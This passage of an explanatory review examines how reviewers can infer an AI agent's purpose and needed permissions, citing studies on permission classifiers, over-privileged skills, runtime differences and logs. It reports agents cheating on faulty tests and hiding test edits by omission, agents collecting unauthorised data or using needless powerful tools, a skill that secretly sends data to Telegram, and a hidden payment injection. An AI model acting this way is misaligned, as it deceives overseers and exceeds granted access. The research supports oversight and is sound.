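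The third check shows how little a list of permissions reveals about an agent's work. When Noyan removed the classifier and applied the fixed rules to each department's full list of permissions, the rules blocked 57 legitimate tasks, only one of which needed both permissions in the forbidden pair.

Predicting permissions from the task also shifts the circularity to the task description. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much access if an attacker has tampered with that description, and all the test tasks were legitimate. A permission can also fit a task outside the agent's job. If a customer asked Order Helper to refund an order she had kept, the classifier could correctly predict that the task needs billing access, but not whether Dana wants the agent to do the task.

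*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) checks individual tool calls in a similar way. A language model answers five set questions about each call, such as whether the user's request justifies its arguments, and fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. The decisions were 31% more consistent than when a model allowed or denied calls directly. In one example, a user asks for a refund to Bob, but the transaction history contains a hidden instruction to pay Eve. The system blocks the payment because Eve isn't in the request. It would help less in the case of the customer who kept her order, since the call would match her request.

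### Removing an action to see whether the task needs it

Instead of predicting what a task needs, a reviewer can take something away and run the task again. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, built software that does this for agent skills:

1. It maps the skill's instructions and code as a graph of actions, such as "send the report".
2. A language model compares each action with the skill's declared purpose. It keeps the actions that look out of place and those that only some tasks would justify.
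3. The model writes user requests that should lead an agent to each remaining action.
4. The software runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once with the action and once without it.
5. The model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded without it. An action that was unauthorised or unnecessary counts as over-privileged for that task.

One real skill, for example, was supposed to record periods of focused work and chart them. It also contained instructions, unnecessary for a user who asks for last week's chart, to send the report to someone on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect the user's network settings and command history.

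The researchers labelled 200 skills by hand, half of them over-privileged, and tested the software on them:

| Unit | Over-privileged cases missed | Legitimate cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whole skills | 5 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Actions in particular tasks | 35 of 507 (7%) | 33 of 230 (14%) |

The F1 score for whole skills was 94.5%. The 14% false-alarm rate in the second row is more relevant to someone reviewing access, who has to decide about particular actions. In a collection of 68,312 public skills, the software flagged 6,590 (9.6%) as over-privileged. After manually checking 300 of these, the researchers estimated that about 94% of the flags were correct.

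They then tried two ways of fixing the over-privileged skills. When they removed or disabled the flagged actions, agents could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks (58%). When they instead restricted each action to the requests that required it, agents completed all 249, although 54 of the original 472 violations remained. An action that is useless for one task can be essential for another, so a reviewer who tests an agent with a single typical request may remove something it needs.

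SkillScope's second step also relies on the declared purpose. If the chart skill's description had presented the Telegram message as a feature, the model might have dropped that action before anyone tested it. The step wrongly dropped only 8 of the 289 over-privileged actions in the labelled skills, but a publisher who knew about it could write a description that presents such an action as a feature.

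The replay also tests whether an action is needed for the user's request, which leaves out what the builder wants. For example, Dana might want Order Helper to record every late parcel so that the shop can claim compensation from the courier. A customer would get the same answer without the record, so SkillScope would probably classify that action as unnecessary.

### The same file in different runtimes

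A runtime is the software that loads an agent's configuration and carries out its tool calls. Two runtimes can treat the same configuration file differently, so a reader who has only the file may misjudge what the agent can do.

A skill's header can include an `allowed-tools` field, which lists the tools the skill may use. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that Claude Code applies this field when it authorises tool use, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it. Under the SDK, the skill can use any tool the surrounding application provides. The skill format's specification permits both behaviours, because it defines the field but does not require runtimes to enforce it.

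Suppose the shop adds a parcel-tracking skill whose `allowed-tools` field lists only `get_order`. A reader could reasonably infer from either runtime's copy that the builder wanted a skill that only looks up orders. But unless the runtime enforces the field, it would not reliably show which tools the skill can use.

Runtimes also differ in how far they isolate a skill from the rest of the computer. The same SKILL.md runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's Claude API, but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, which now offers isolation as an option. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* argues that nobody can tell whether a given degree of isolation is adequate, because a skill doesn't have to declare what it needs.

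A runtime can hide a skill that the configuration includes. In *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library for research agents, 25 of 163 skills contain settings for a particular runtime. If a skill fails an eligibility check in those settings, the agent may never see it. If the settings are in the wrong format, the runtime silently skips the check and doesn't supply the skill's credentials.

Some differences appear only when someone runs the skill. *AEVAL* (2026), a testing system, ran skills in several coding runtimes and found differences in how they called tools, set up working folders and kept information between turns. An inventory should therefore record which runtime each agent uses, and a reviewer should test the agent in that runtime.

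Logs need the same caution. Gao (2026), in *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents*, compared records from 126 runs of three coding agents, some with deliberate faults. The first agent's records contained no skill runs, the second's contained complete runs but no failures, and the third's contained apparent failures even in sessions where nothing had gone wrong. Someone who took these logs at face value might conclude that the first agent never used skills and the third kept failing.

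### Reconstructing a request from tool calls

Once a reviewer knows how a runtime keeps its logs, the tool calls can reveal a good deal about what a user wanted. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentMiner*, studied this as a threat to privacy. The company that runs an MCP server sees the calls an agent makes to its tools, but not the user's original request. The researchers tested whether it could reconstruct the request from three sources:

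1. The tool's name and description suggest a general purpose, such as finding out which languages people speak in a country.
2. The arguments add details. `BR` probably means Brazil.
3. The result confirms or corrects the guess. "Portuguese" fits Brazil.

A language model follows these steps for every call and then combines its guesses into one statement of intent. Six models reconstructed the requests in ToolACE, a dataset of synthetic conversations with tool calls, and three other models judged whether each reconstruction matched the request. On average, the judges accepted 73% to 86% of the reconstructions, depending on which model made them. Leaving out any one of the three sources lowered the score by 14% to 22%.

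Newer models may do better. But no person checked the matches, and the judges could be generous. In one example, a user asked for heart-healthy foods and a week-long diet plan. The reconstructed intent was to manage high blood pressure, borderline cholesterol and prediabetes through diet, which includes the reason for the request but omits the plan.

The experiment suggests that a tool manifest alone leaves out much of the available evidence. Suppose Order Helper's log shows that it looked up an order, found that the parcel was three days late, and set the delivery charge to zero. A reader could infer that customers get the delivery charge refunded when a parcel is late, a rule Dana never wrote down.

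### Why a session's intent is not the agent's purpose

That log entry would still not prove that Dana wanted the refund, because a persistent customer might have talked the agent into it. Yao and colleagues reconstructed what one user wanted in one conversation, not an agent's standing purpose, which is the job its builder gave it for all conversations.

Combining thousands of sessions would show what people use the agent for, but some parts of its purpose produce no tool calls. If Dana told Order Helper never to discuss other customers' orders, it might correctly refuse a request without using any tools. It might also use none when it can answer a question from the conversation.

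Agents also sometimes use tools they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studied this behaviour in simulations where a less powerful tool would have been enough, and examined agents that switched to a more powerful tool after a temporary failure. If Order Helper had a second billing tool that could only read records, it might still use `update_billing_record` to look up a charge. A reviewer who kept every tool that appeared in the logs would then keep one the agent didn't need.

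### Asking the agent for a reason and checking the effects

A log records what an agent did but not why. In *EPISTEME* (2026), Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues describe a runtime that requires a coding agent to give its reasons. The agent can't run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) until it has declared which of seven types the command belongs to and why it is needed. Three types, such as "collect information", commit the agent to changing nothing, while the other four, such as "clean up", allow changes.

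The runtime compares the files before and after a command and keeps the record outside the agent's workspace, where the agent can't alter it. If an agent declares that it is only testing a hypothesis but its command disables a line in a test file, the changed file contradicts the declaration.

The researchers tested the system with programming tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, because the tests contradicted the specification or each other. Two models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. In some of those 49 runs they changed the tests, but in most they wrote code tailored to the faulty test.

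| Result for the 49 cheating runs | Number |
|---|---|
| The agent's stated reason disclosed the cheating | 44 (90%) |
| The files contradicted the declared type | 3 (6%) |
| Neither exposed the cheating | 5 (10%) |

All three contradictions were in runs where the agent had also disclosed the cheating, so checking the effects exposed no other runs with cheating. This is partly because agents made most of their edits with a separate editing tool. The runtime assigned the type of those edits, so there was no declaration from the agent for the effects to contradict.

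The 90% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 96%, and it may overstate what a reviewer would catch in ordinary use. Two people judged the stated reasons, but only for runs already classified as cheating. A reviewer who had to find those 49 runs among 400 could miss more of them. Bobadilla and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate for the honest runs, so we don't know how much work it would take to investigate every suspicious reason.

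A stated reason has the same weakness as a stated purpose, because the party under review writes it. These agents were mostly open about what they were doing, but in three of the five hidden cases, the agent's reason described a faulty test without mentioning that the agent was about to change it. An agent that wanted to conceal its actions could make omissions like this every time.

Observed effects are harder for the agent to fake, but they are harder to collect outside a programming workspace. For Order Helper, the shop would need the billing system's own record of the refund and the mail system's record of the message. Those records would show that a customer received the money, but the shop would still have to decide whether she should have received it.

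### Different runs of the same agent

A single run can mislead about what an agent normally does. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions. The agent met between 105 and 123 of 149 marking criteria in each run. The total cost differed by up to 17% between consecutive runs, and a single question could cost more than five times as much as in the previous run.

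In DFAH-Bench, a benchmark that repeats financial decisions, agents reached the same decision 94% to 95% of the time but followed exactly the same sequence of tools only 67% to 69% of the time. Repeated runs may therefore make it easier to infer an agent's general job than the tools the job requires.

Even a detailed record can leave the cause of a failure unclear. Galeone and colleagues gave four language models the records of 20 failed attempts. The models identified the same fault as the researchers' software in 75 of 80 comparisons. But when asked where the fault lay, they attributed it to the agent's underlying model in 66 of 80 answers, while the researchers' rules attributed 13 of the 20 failures to the agent's instructions. The researchers explain that the models identified who made the mistake, while the rules identified who could fix it. A reviewer who sees Order Helper refuse a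 refund has a similar problem, because the log may not show whether the model misunderstood the prompt or Dana left something out of it.

### Functions that rarely appear

An agent may also have a function that no one has needed yet. If a function comes up in a share p of sessions, and sessions are independent, the probability that it never appears in n sessions is

Pr(never appears) = (1 − p)^n

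Suppose one customer in 500 is entitled to a refund for a late parcel. A reviewer who reads 100 sessions has an 82% chance of seeing no such customer. Reading about 1,500 sessions would reduce that chance to 5%. The calculation could still mislead, because late parcels may be concentrated in December and a reviewer who read only summer logs could miss them all.

A reviewer who removed the billing tool because it hadn't appeared in the logs might break a function that is needed only occasionally. Test requests can help, but only if someone thinks to include a late parcel. SkillScope bases its requests on the actions in a skill's instructions and code, so it could test the billing tool but would have no source for the lateness rule.

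### Too much data from permitted tools

An agent can exceed its job without using a forbidden tool. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks that each had a permitted solution and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. None of the tasks involved an attack on the agent. In one task, agents had to draft a follow-up email. The contact record they had was enough, but one agent also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

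The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Collecting too much data was much more common than using a forbidden tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, took unauthorised data in 54% of the tasks and used an unauthorised tool in 19%. Overstepping was usually avoidable, since 86% of the tasks had at least one run, across eight models, that succeeded within the rules.

Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt the agents, so these percentages don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. When they repeated the test, each model's overall rate was stable, with a standard deviation below two percentage points, so repeated testing can measure a model's tendency to overstep even though individual runs differ.

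Suppose a customer asks where her parcel is, and Order Helper uses `get_order` to read all her orders from the past five years. The tool is in the manifest, the permission is valid and the name in the log looks normal. A reviewer could notice the extra orders by comparing the call's arguments with the customer's question. But to decide whether reading them was wrong, the reviewer would need to know whether Dana wanted the agent to check for repeated refund claims.
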